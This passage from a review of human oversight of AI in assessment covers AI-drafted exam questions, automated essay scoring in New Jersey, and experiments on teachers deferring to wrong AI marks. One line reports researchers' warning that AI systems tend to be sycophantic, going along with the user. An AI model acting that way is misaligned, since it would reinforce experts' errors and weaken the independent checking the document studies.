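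*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, is less reassuring. Clinicians who teach family medicine edited 30 items drafted by ChatGPT-5.1. When 73 doctors took the test, the edited items were worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones than 30 items that educators had written themselves. The editors may have accepted wrong options that they would never have written, or they may have kept to their usual standard and been unable to see the fault.

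As a precaution, an item writer could follow the order of work in the Australian study and note down the correct answer and the most likely mistakes before asking the model for a draft. If the draft's distractors were weaker than the writer's own, the writer would at least notice.

### What the record contains

Collaborators also assume that their shared work leaves a record of who decided what, which they can show if a candidate challenges a question. Chat software should be good at this because it can save every prompt and reply, whereas a person writing alone may keep no notes.

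The Swiss instructor saved everything, but Burke describes the full logs as "long, fragmented" and in need of context, and offers them only on request. In the Hawaiian project, NotebookLM deleted its conversation history after each session to protect the test's contents, so the record consists of exported reports and written notes of decisions. The project did require every analytic claim to cite a source document, so someone can still check a claim later. A short note of the main decisions on each item would probably be more useful to an appeals panel than a full transcript.

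A complete transcript records what the expert changed, but if the expert accepts a draft unchanged, the transcript looks the same whether they thought hard about it or barely read it.

### Whether revision uses up the time saved

The collaborator view would lose much of its appeal if experts spent the time they saved on drafting in correcting the drafts. The best figures on this come from Law, So and colleagues (2025), in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*. They logged the hours that went into two sets of 100 items for an emergency medicine examination in Hong Kong, one drafted by ChatGPT-4o and the other by 26 experts:

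| Person-hours | AI drafts | Human drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections | 4 | 5 |
| Editing | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24.5** | **96** |

Nearly all of the time saved came from the writing, and revision didn't cancel it out. However, this was closer to delegation than to writing together, since reviewers commented on finished drafts and the team pasted their comments into ChatGPT. Experts who guided every draft would need longer. The psychometricians took five minutes per item on the social work test, and at that rate 100 items would take a little over eight hours, still far less than 71 hours.

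*A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* in the training of health professionals reports that writing a question takes 5 to 15 minutes with ChatGPT and 30 to 60 minutes for an educator, though all the ChatGPT questions needed editing. Burke estimates that the Swiss instructor spent about twice as long reviewing as the model spent generating, and that the ratio improved as the prompts got better. AI does seem to save drafting time, but it is less certain how much of that saving remains after a demanding review.

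### Whether a co-author can also be the check

The main objection to the collaborator view is that an expert who helps to write a question can no longer check it independently. Someone who chose the scenario, wrote the prompt and revised the draft three times will be inclined to like the result. If the expert's misunderstanding went into the prompt, the question will match it and look correct to them. The AI is unlikely to make up for this. Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann warn that such systems tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they go along with the user.

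Human co-authors have the same weakness, and testing programmes deal with it by sending items to people who didn't write them. Supporters of the collaborator view can reply that a separate panel could review items written with AI too. The best example is a Swiss examination for specialists in gynaecology and obstetrics, described in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026). The team refined a prompt over several rounds, generated 90 drafts with ChatGPT-4o, discarded half and edited the rest. It then sent the remaining 45 items, along with 23 written by human experts, to a national review board of about 15 specialists. The board knew that some items came from AI, but not which ones.

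The board approved 23 of the 45 AI-drafted items (51%) and 15 of the 23 others (65%), a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few items. The rejections strongly support the objection, because nearly half of the AI-drafted items failed after the people who prepared them had judged them good enough to submit. They also support the reply, since the board stopped those items from reaching candidates. Each approved AI-drafted item took nearly four AI drafts, which is one reason to count hours per approved item and not per draft.

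Few of the other studies had so independent a check:

| Study | Review by people who had not produced the work | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Burke | None | The previous year's classes |
| Kıyak and Kononowicz | Recommended but not carried out | None |
| *Expanding the Team* | Five social work experts from the programme | None |
| Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann | Final approval by KĀʻEO staff | None |
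| Ersozlu and colleagues | None, though assessors discussed their differences | The same assessors without AI, on another portfolio |
| Sze and colleagues | None, as the same team edited and checked the items | Items written by educators |
| Law and colleagues | Six experts, who knew which items came from AI | Items written by experts |
| Anschuetz and colleagues | About 15 experts, who did not know | Items written by experts |

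This is a good reply, but a panel that can reject the finished item is still a gatekeeper, so collaboration gives gatekeepers better drafts rather than replacing them. It is still unclear whether the drafts are better. None of these studies compared items that experts guided throughout with items that the same model drafted from one good prompt and experts reviewed only at the end, which would be the most direct test of the collaborator view.

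Using a panel for scores would take a lot of time, because every portfolio needs its own judgement. It would be quicker to have a second assessor mark some of the portfolios without seeing the AI's feedback. On the Australian figures, re-marking a fifth of them would add an average of about 16 minutes per portfolio, for a total of 29 minutes. That is more than double the time with AI alone, but well below the 79 minutes that assessors took without it.

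## The supervisor view, that people should set the rules and check samples

An assessor who re-marks every fifth portfolio can't correct the other four, but can find out whether the marking as a whole is going wrong. Supporters of the supervisor view would rely mainly on such checks and let software produce most scores.

Testing programmes already treat human scorers this way. On New Jersey's spring 2024 state tests, according to the technical report (New Meridian, 2025), the contractor, Pearson, arranged a second score for at least 10% of answers and had supervisors reread about 5% of those that people had scored, but nobody approved each score. As in Texas, Pearson also mixed in answers with known scores and dropped scorers who kept falling short. Supporters can fairly ask why an engine should need a person behind every score when a human scorer doesn't. One answer is that a bad engine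 can affect nearly everyone's essays, not only the ones a single scorer reads.

Sampling can also let people score an essay without being influenced by the engine's score, which is harder when they are asked to approve it. Pearson's second scorers couldn't tell whether an essay already had a score. A teacher who confirms or changes a suggested mark has usually seen that mark before judging the answer.

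Another argument for checking samples is the volume of work. According to Pearson's product page *Automated Scoring*, its system has scored millions of large-scale tests since 2015. In New Jersey, about 100,000 students in each of seven grades take the state English test, and each student now writes one essay. If reading an essay takes three minutes, reading all 700,000 twice would take 70,000 hours, or almost 300 people working full time for six weeks. Reading a 10% sample once would take about 15 people over the same period.

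The two full readings would cost $2.8 million a year, assuming $40 an hour including training and supervision. That is about a tenth of the yearly value of the state's current testing contract, which makes it expensive but possible. It would be much harder to afford if the test had several essays, and much harder to finish in time if schools wanted results within days.

Supporters also think that people's time is better spent on the rubric than on scoring. A person can score about 20 essays in an hour, but an hour spent agreeing on what the rubric means can affect every score. In its *Responses to Electronic Questions* (2024), the New Jersey Department of Education told bidders that it expected them to train engines on answers from the state's students and on its educators' interpretation of the rubric. Lorié and Dadey warn that less human oversight increases the threat to validity, but they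 think expert work of this kind, with quality checks throughout, makes a programme less dependent on the AI.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian exams, gives people similar jobs, including approving the scoring model and monitoring its performance. But it also has people determine the final grades, so it only partly follows the supervisor view.

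The supervisor view suits scoring better than question writing, because a wrong score outside the sample harms one student, while a faulty question can harm everyone who takes the test. New Jersey treats the two differently, and state officials said AI did not create any of the questions on the new state tests.

### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

A person *in the loop* decides each case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a classification of human roles in AI systems, contrasts this with a person *on the loop*, who watches the system produce results by default and can stop it or change what it does. These two roles differ in whether a result would appear if the person did nothing. A person *over the loop* sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its overall results.

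A teacher is in the loop if they must confirm every suggested mark before the student receives it. A scoring director is on the loop if they follow the daily agreement figures and can send a batch of essays to human scorers. A state testing director is over the loop if they approve the rubric and the minimum agreement rate before the test and study the totals afterwards.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) makes a good argument that being in the loop is not necessarily the strongest form of control. If a person has to approve every output and does so as a matter of routine, the approval provides no oversight. A supervisor can become just as passive, and this is hard to spot because someone who studies the monitoring figures and rightly decides to do nothing looks the same as someone who never opened them. A programme could check by occasionally adding a batch of deliberately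 bad scores to the figures and seeing whether anyone reacts.

### How New Jersey changed its scoring

New Jersey used to have a person score every essay, and now has people check an engine and handle the answers it finds difficult. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* gives much of the history, and state documents confirm some of it:

| | Essays scored by the engine alone | Basis for the figure |
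|---|---|---|
| Around 2016 | None | Recollection of a former state testing director |
| Spring 2024 | About 90% | Planning assumption in the technical report |
| 2025 | About 90% | Statement by a state spokesperson |
| Spring 2026 | About 75% | Assumption in the contractor's bid |

The former director, Jeffrey Hauger, recalls that one person and one engine scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if their scores were far apart. New Jersey then belonged to PARCC, a group of states that shared tests. Ravipati (2016) reported in *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* on a plan for PARCC essays that relied more on engines. Engines would score about two-thirds of the essays, people would score the rest, and a random 10% would get a second score. States could still choose to have people score everything, so New Jersey may have chosen an approach between the two.

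By spring 2024, Pearson's engine was the default scorer. People scored the essays that came in while the engine was still in training, and Pearson used their scores to train it. People also scored essays on which the engine was likely to be wrong. To find these essays, Pearson took the engine's scores, which were decimals such as 3.4, and measured how often the engine agreed with people within each narrow band of decimals. Essays in the bands with poor agreement went to human scorers, whose scores replaced the engine's.

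If an engine did not meet the state's quality criteria, Pearson sent more bands to people until the remaining scores passed, or tried a different model. This is a sensible way to use people's time, but a pass applied only to the essays the engine kept. In the sample that received two scores, exact agreement averaged between 73% and 82%, depending on the grade and the part of the rubric. The minimum was 65%.

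Cambium took over for the tests introduced in spring 2026, under a two-year contract worth $58.7 million. In its bid, it estimated that trained people would score 25% of all responses. The state's request for bids, the New Jersey Department of Education's *New Jersey English Language Arts and Mathematics Next Generation Statewide Assessment Program* (2024), requires people to give a second score to only 10% of the answers that the engine scores. The two scores must match at least 70% of the time and be within one point of each other at least 90% of the time. Otherwise, the contractor must retrain the engine at its own expense.

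Human scorers have to meet the same two rates, but the state requires a second reading of at least 20% of their papers, twice the share it requires for the engine. The difference may be reasonable, since a large group of people can vary in more ways than one program, but an undetected fault in the engine would affect far more students.

### The union's objection

Steve Beatty, president of the New Jersey Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, called AI scoring risky. He worried that a student might fail and only later learn that the software had made a mistake. The union opposes high-stakes testing, but Beatty said that if the tests continue, trained educators should score them. He said a person should at least recheck the writing of any student who fails.

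Michael Yaple, the state's spokesperson, replied that the system flags unusual and borderline answers for human review, and that regular checks compare the engine's scores with human ones. He added that Cambium doesn't use generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can make things up. That eases the concern about invented content, but the engine can still give an answer the wrong score.

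The state has since described a safeguard that partly does what Beatty asked for. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an extra person scores the writing of students who are within two points of the pass mark and received the lowest possible score on both parts of the writing rubric. On the graduation test, where the pass mark is 450, this covers a student with 449 and the lowest writing scores, but not a student with 447, or one with 449 and slightly better writing scores. The request for bids also describes how school districts can ask for a rescore, but it mentions only answers that people originally scored.

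Students who fail the graduation test can retake it, use another approved test or submit a portfolio, so an error need not keep them from getting a diploma. Still, meeting Beatty's minimum demand would take fairly little work. If 20,000 of about 100,000 students failed, having a person read each of their essays once would take about 1,000 hours.

### What a sample of 1,000 can detect

Sampling works best when an engine gets slightly worse at scoring everything, perhaps because of a faulty update. Suppose that the engine and human scorers normally agree exactly on 70% of essays, and that people give a second score to a random 1,000. The agreement rate in the sample will vary by chance, and its typical variation, the *standard error*, is

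√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 0.01449, or about 1.4 percentage points

where p is the expected agreement and n is the number of essays. If the sample shows 67%, agreement has fallen by three points, or about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a figure that low only about once in 50 samples, so a supervisor should suspect a real problem.

One sample won't always reveal a real fall of this size, because chance can also push the figure up. If the supervisor investigates any result below 67.6%, a sound engine will cause a false alarm about 5% of the time, and the supervisor will catch a true fall to 67% about two times in three. A second sample of 1,000 raises the chance of catching the fall at least once to almost nine in ten, but it also makes false alarms more common. In New Jersey, a tenth of one grade's essays is about 10,000, and a sample of that size would bring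 the standard error below half a point and make a three-point fall very hard to miss.

The supervisor has to compare the figure with the engine's usual performance as well as the contract's minimum. An engine that normally reaches 80% could lose nine points and still meet New Jersey's 70% requirement. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) advise in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* that no single threshold suits every test, because the right one depends on what the test measures and how the scores could affect people.

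### Where supervision could fail

This reasoning holds only if the sample represents all the essays. A random 10% should be representative, but a quarter of answers sent to people might not be, because many may have been sent because they were difficult for the engine to score. Measuring the engine's agreement with human scorers on those difficult answers would make it look worse than it is, and leaving them out would show only how it does on easier ones. The answers used for training may also be unrepresentative. In 2024, Pearson trained its engine on essays that arrived early, and the schools that test first may not be typical. Pearson tried to compensate by giving priority to places where it expected more diverse groups of students.

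Supervisors also assume that failures will show in the statistics. Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, an advocacy group, worries that engines will score students with an unusual style too low. If only a few students write that way, their scores will barely change the overall agreement rate. If human scorers also score the style too low, the rate won't change at all.

Breaking the figures down by group helps, but the figures for small groups are imprecise. In 2024, the state's criteria allowed agreement between the engine and people to be up to 5.25 points lower than agreement between two people. The criteria applied to any group with at least 50 answers of each kind. With 50 answers and 70% agreement, the standard error is about 6.5 points. In the smallest groups, chance could therefore easily produce a gap large enough to fail the engine, or hide a real gap of that size.

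Finally, someone has to be able to stop or redo the scoring before the results do any harm. New Meridian explains that Pearson stored demographic data separately to protect students' privacy, so it could compare groups only after the engine was in use. If the engine persistently failed some groups, the programme would consider deleting its scores and returning to human scoring until it had a better model. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* also looks for ways to get human scores back sooner, so the agency can reprogram the engine earlier in the testing period. In 2025, Massachusetts officials had to deal with about 1,400 incorrect scores blamed on AI grading errors.

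New Jersey had plenty of time for corrections in 2026 because it had to set new pass marks before reporting results. Students finished the graduation test by 1 April, and the state released score reports on 17 August, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026). The state plans to release the spring 2027 results on 23 April. If testing ends at about the same time of year, that leaves roughly three weeks to score the essays, study the samples and fix any errors. The contract's clause on retraining the engine doesn't mention rescoring essays the engine has already scored. If they aren't rescored, the students whose essays exposed a fault could keep the faulty scores.

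## Do people correct an AI score that is wrong?

Gatekeepers, collaborators and supervisors all have to correct wrong scores when they see them, but two well-known biases might stop them. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A marker who anchors would also stay close to a colleague's number, whereas automation bias depends on knowing that the number came from a machine. A large experiment with Greek teachers partly separates the two.

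### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

In an online survey, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) asked working teachers to mark one student exercise each, in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were right and which were wrong. The teacher also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

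The suggested score of 5 was always wrong. For about half of the teachers, four of the five parts were right, so the work deserved an 8 and the suggestion was three points too low. For the others, only one part was right, so the work deserved a 2 and the suggestion was three points too high. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system.

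They then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the mark the answer deserved. The distance would be 0 for a teacher who fully corrected the error and 3 for one who left the 5 unchanged.

| Suggested mark | Average error left, colleague's label | Average error left, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
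| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested score was too low, teachers corrected less of the error if the suggestion was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error that remained under the colleague label, after adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Without this adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or 14%. Either difference is modest for one exercise marked out of 10, but the effect would matter more if software repeatedly underrated the same students.

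For lenient suggestions, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that a combined analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases. This is unexpected given the separate estimates, which differ by 0.41 points with a standard error of roughly 0.28 if treated as independent.

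The plan that the researchers registered before the experiment, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), gives another reason for caution. It describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, but its public part doesn't mention harsh or lenient errors. The part that isn't public may include the comparison between them. If the researchers added that comparison later, the finding that teachers defer only to a strict AI needs replication before anyone relies on it.

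### Much of the error survived under either label

The size of the remaining errors is more worrying than the difference between the labels. Although these teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them, they left 46% of the harsh mistake in place when they thought a colleague had made it, and 53% when they thought the AI had. For the lenient mistake, they left 64% under a colleague's label and 60% under the AI's. Goulas and colleagues write in their introduction that scepticism led teachers to "fully close the gap" when the AI was lenient, but in their results about 1.8 of the 3 points remained.

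These averages don't show how individual teachers behaved. Every teacher might have raised the harsh 5 to about 6.6, or 46% might have left it at 5 while the rest gave the full 8. A school would want to know which, because in the second case it could look for the teachers who never change a mark.

The study can't show how much of the remaining error was due to anchoring, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion. Some teachers might have given less than 8 anyway because they thought the wrong answer was the most important one. Others might have given a weak student more than 2 for effort, and several commented at the end that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they mark. The researchers checked that moving the merited mark by a point in either direction didn't change their conclusions about the label, but that check can't show what marks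 teachers would have given without seeing the 5.

If anchoring explains most of the remaining error, the AI label is the smaller part of the problem. Even if teachers treated software exactly as they treat a colleague, they would still leave nearly half of the error uncorrected when a score was too harsh.

The task was also much simpler than ordinary marking. Each teacher marked a single exercise, the survey typically took about seven minutes, and no real student's grade depended on it. With an essay, a teacher would have to find the error before correcting it. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers either rely more on the software or think more independently.

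### Which teachers deferred most

For harsh marks, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers, and 0.49 among teachers who rated their own technological skills highly. The increase was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and teachers less confident with technology. It was larger for men than for women, but the difference was not significant.

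Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents younger, better qualified and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But in the study itself, Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals for some of these groups overlap. An effect can easily be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when its true size is the same in both. A school would be unwise to pick its reviewers by age or degree on this evidence.

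### Did teachers think the AI was more able?

The researchers think that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they saw the AI as competent. After entering their own mark, teachers had rated whoever, or whatever, gave the 5 on ability, responsibility and three other qualities, from −5 to +5. The researchers used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For ability, the calculation multiplies two smaller effects:

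effect through ability = (effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (effect of perceived ability on the error left)

For harsh marks, the product was 0.218 points, or 73% of the total effect of 0.30. In a separate calculation, responsibility accounted for 47% of the effect. The two shares add up to 120%, so they must overlap.

Goulas and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the AI label made the grader seem more able, and that teachers left more of the error when the grader seemed able. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, in both the harsh and the lenient case. These two statements are very hard to reconcile. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the first effect in the formula is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second effect is negative too. Teachers would then have left less of the error when they thought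 the grader was more able, which is the opposite of deference. The published table doesn't settle this because it gives only the product and the average ratings for both labels combined.

The researchers point out that teachers saw the AI as less able than a human colleague, but that this gap was smaller when the AI was harsh, as though strictness were a sign of competence. They also report that teachers' ratings of a human colleague depended on whether the colleague was harsh or lenient, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This suggests another explanation, that teachers are particularly willing to overrule a colleague who seems mean and don't react to software in the same way.

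Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers called the AI less competent and less accountable but still deferred to its harsh mark more than to a colleague's. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may also have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just entered. The effect of the label on harsh marks is therefore much better established than the reason for it.

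### When AI scores help and when they mislead

A figure from an AI detection tool can affect the marks teachers give, even though it isn't a score. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to evaluate the same Chinese course paper alongside a fictitious report on how much of it AI had written. Teachers who saw 87% gave the paper lower marks than those who saw 7%, and rated its originality, language and logical structure lower. A lower rating for originality is understandable if a teacher doubts that the student wrote the paper, but its logic is the same whoever wrote it. Only 16 of the teachers had used an AI detection tool before, so people with more experience of these tools' mistakes might react less strongly.

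Other experiments found that seeing AI scores made graders more accurate on average. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, had 10 trainee teachers and five experienced ones mark 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. The graders first worked alone. They then saw a language model's score, its level of confidence and an explanation, and could revise their marks:

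| Agreement with the reference scores (kappa) | Alone | After seeing the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The AI by itself | 0.73 | |

The improvement for experienced teachers could be due to chance. Trainees improved more, but on average they would have done even better by copying the AI's scores. Nobody marked the essays twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine when unreliable AI feedback might mislead graders.

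In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, before and after seeing an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they used 26 of these changes in their analysis. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

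The experts rated how far they agreed with each AI score. Given a planted error and a sound score, each chosen at random, these ratings would identify the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the experts were clearly checking, but they didn't reliably spot errors of two points or more, even though the researchers had kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video.

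The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. These averages exclude the scores that the researchers had tampered with, so they measure only how much the AI's unaltered scores helped. A researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which may have made experts who moved towards the AI's scores look more accurate.

These gains are compatible with the Greek results. If graders move towards whatever score they see, their average accuracy will improve when most of the scores are good, even though they become less accurate when a score is bad. A better average therefore doesn't show that people catch the AI's mistakes. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports better feedback from a trial in which 11 teaching assistants could accept, reject or edit an AI's judgements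 of economics essays, but that doesn't show that they caught its mistakes either.

### Correcting a score that was right

People can also overrule the AI when it is right. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified test questions by the kind of thinking each one required. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were correct only 29.4% of the time, though those questions may have been unusually hard to classify.

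Suppose that software marks 1,000 answers, each out of 10, and gets 900 right but marks the other 100 three points too low, for a total error of 300 points. If teachers reviewed every mark and corrected the low ones as far as the Greek teachers did under the AI label, the total would fall to about 158 points. But if they also changed the 900 correct marks by an average of 0.2 points, they would add 180 points of error. The total would then be 338 points, which is more than with no review.

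An experiment in which every suggestion is wrong can't show whether teachers do this. It also can't show whether a remedy makes them better at telling good scores from bad ones or only makes them more suspicious of all scores.

### Hiding the score, explaining it and training teachers

The best-supported remedy is to hide the AI's score until the person has entered their own. The argument for it is mostly logical, since people can't anchor on a score they haven't seen. Large programmes already do this when they check samples. Pearson's second scorers in New Jersey couldn't tell whether an essay already had a score, and Texas hides the engine's scores from its human scorers.

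It is less clear what happens if the person then sees the AI's score and can change their own. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainee teachers predict students' final grades from eight facts about each student, such as earlier grades and absences. Half saw an AI prediction before making their own, and half saw it afterwards. The two groups' final predictions were about equally accurate, but those who predicted first felt less confident.

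This is only weak evidence against hiding scores. The study was small, the trainees were predicting grades instead of judging work, and the researchers didn't plant errors. If the AI's predictions were usually good, seeing them first would do little harm on average. Hiding scores matters most when the AI is badly wrong, and this study provides little evidence about that case.

The main drawback of hiding the score is the time it takes, so a programme might do it only for a random sample and for students close to a pass mark. If the two marks differed widely, another person could judge the answer without seeing either mark.

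There is less evidence that explanations help. The experienced teachers in the essay study rated the AI's explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, but people may find an explanation helpful even when it supports a wrong score. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues compared graders who saw explanations with graders who saw only scores. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from relying too much on automation.

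The AI's confidence may be more useful, since teachers can use it to decide which scores to check. In the essay study, the system's kappa was only 0.55 on essays it scored with low confidence. People who had seen its output did better on those essays, with kappas of 0.57 for trainees and 0.68 for experienced teachers. But confidence levels can't help with errors the system makes confidently, and high confidence might even discourage teachers from checking.

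There is hardly any direct evidence on whether training helps. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the Greek experiment's researchers are developing a course. Megalokonomou argues that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just be told that AI can be wrong. This sounds sensible, but the course has no published results. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module based on the experiment, lists a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce over-reliance. Training that dealt only with attitudes to AI would also not address anchoring.

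Students can also check AI marks, and they have a strong motive to find ones that are too harsh. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a Turkish university course in which students made 185 appeals against AI marks. The mark changed in 74% of cases. A language model also reviewed the appeals, so it may sometimes have accepted an appeal against a correct mark. Appeals are also unlikely to correct lenient marks, because few students will complain about those.

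### Trials under way and the experiment still missing

Members of the Greek team have registered two more trials, but neither registration includes results yet. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a plan for about 1,500 teachers to mark with no suggestion, with an AI mark, or with an AI mark and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks are wrong, so the trial could show whether giving a reason helps teachers tell which ones. The researchers planned to finish the survey in November 2025.

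*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a plan for a study in which 3,000 teachers each mark a real handwritten script. A third work alone, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant the researchers designed to be either fair or harsh. The researchers also vary the student's name to test whether AI reduces or increases bias. The planned end date was July 2026.

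Unlike the original experiment, both trials include teachers who mark without AI, which should make it possible to separate the effect of an AI suggestion from teachers' ordinary disagreements about marks. But the chatbot trial has no lenient assistant, so it can't repeat the comparison between harsh and lenient errors. Neither plan mentions asking teachers to commit to a mark before they see the AI's, so the most promising remedy would remain untested.

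A better experiment would give each teacher a batch of real answers whose marks a panel had already agreed on without AI. Most of the AI's marks would be right, and the others would be too harsh or too lenient by different amounts. One group of teachers would see no AI marks, another would see them from the start, and a third would see them only after entering their own. The researchers would count the errors teachers corrected and the correct marks they changed to wrong ones, and measure how long they took.

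Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correction rate from 50% to 60%, it would need about 390 wrong AI marks in each group. If each teacher marked 20 answers, two of them with a wrong AI mark, each group would need about 200 teachers, or somewhat more because the same teacher's decisions tend to be alike. The Greek experiment recruited more than twice as many teachers as the three groups would need in total.

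Regulators could also use research on this question. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, recommends monitoring how well people and AI work together, and treats how much human involvement is enough as an open question. Studies of the software alone can't answer it. *What a difference two years make* (2026), a study of AI-assisted scoring of a physics exam, estimates how many scoring decisions a review policy would leave to the AI, but defers the human review process to a separate study.

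## Do expert reviewers catch faulty test questions?

In the Greek experiment, the researchers knew what mark the work deserved, so they could measure how much of an error teachers left in place. There is rarely such a clear answer to check against when experts review test questions. A testing programme can count the questions its experts reject, but it usually doesn't know how many they should have rejected.

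Whether experts catch a fault also depends on what kind it is. An expert who reads "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" can see at once that 2/5 is the wrong key. Experts can also notice that a sentence is ambiguous, or that a mathematics question matches the construct poorly because it mostly tests reading. But nobody can tell just by reading a question that 45% of pupils will get it right, that strong pupils will do no better on it than weak ones, or that girls will find it harder than boys of equal ability. Experts can only predict these things, and the programme has to measure them from test takers' answers.

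### Predicting how people will answer

Some programmes rely on such predictions to set a pass mark. In the Angoff method, each member of a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates how likely that candidate is to get each question right. The sum of the estimates is the pass mark. On a 50-question test, estimates that average 0.6 give a pass mark of 30.

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on each question of a 50-question science test. The teachers should have been unusually good at this because they knew the students, whereas a reviewer for a national exam has to make the same kind of estimate about strangers. Impara and Plake found that the teachers' estimates were more accurate for all their students together than for the borderline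 ones, but not highly accurate in either case.

Teachers tend to be better at ranking questions from easy to hard than at estimating what share of students will answer correctly. A reviewer might therefore see that one AI-drafted question is easier than another but miss that both are too easy for the exam.

Experts find it hard to explain differences between groups even after statistics have identified which questions to examine. In *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999) compared the English and French versions of a Canadian province's grade 6 tests. Statistics flagged 7 mathematics items and 26 social studies items, but reviewers could trace only 2 of the mathematics items and 6 of the social studies items to differences in translation.

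The other 25 items weren't necessarily unfair, and some of the flags may have been false alarms. But someone who compared the two versions before the test would probably have found nothing wrong with most of these items. Duolingo's reviewers had similar trouble spotting bias between nationalities. So fairness review can't replace an analysis of test takers' answers.

The analysis can't replace the review either. It compares people with similar total scores, so it assumes that the totals are fair. If every question on a test were equally unfair to one group, that group's totals would fall too, and each question would look fair. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* points out that no comparison based on the test's own scores can reveal this. A reviewer who knew the group well might notice the unfairness.

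### A study with known faults

Engelhard and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, came closest to measuring what reviewers catch. They assembled 75 items and classified their flaws in advance. After some training, 39 working members of a review committee judged whether each item had any of eight types of cultural flaw, such as unfairly favouring males or females, or any of eight types of technical flaw, such as a factual error.

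The reviewers' judgments matched the advance classification 83% to 94% of the time. They were more accurate on cultural flaws than on technical ones, and some reviewers were significantly more accurate than others.

These figures count correct approvals as well as correct objections, so a reviewer can score high without catching any factual errors. Suppose that 10 of the 75 items contain a factual error. A reviewer who notices none of them still agrees with the researchers about the 65 sound items, and so is 87% accurate. A reviewer who catches eight of the ten and wrongly objects to three sound items is 93% accurate. Both results fall within the published range.

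Cultural flaws were the easier kind to catch here, even though reviewers did badly with translated tests, probably because the definition of a flaw was different. Here an item counted as flawed if it fitted one of the researchers' categories, even without evidence that any group had done worse on it. Reviewers can be good at recognising what other experts would call unfair but poor at predicting which questions a group will find harder.

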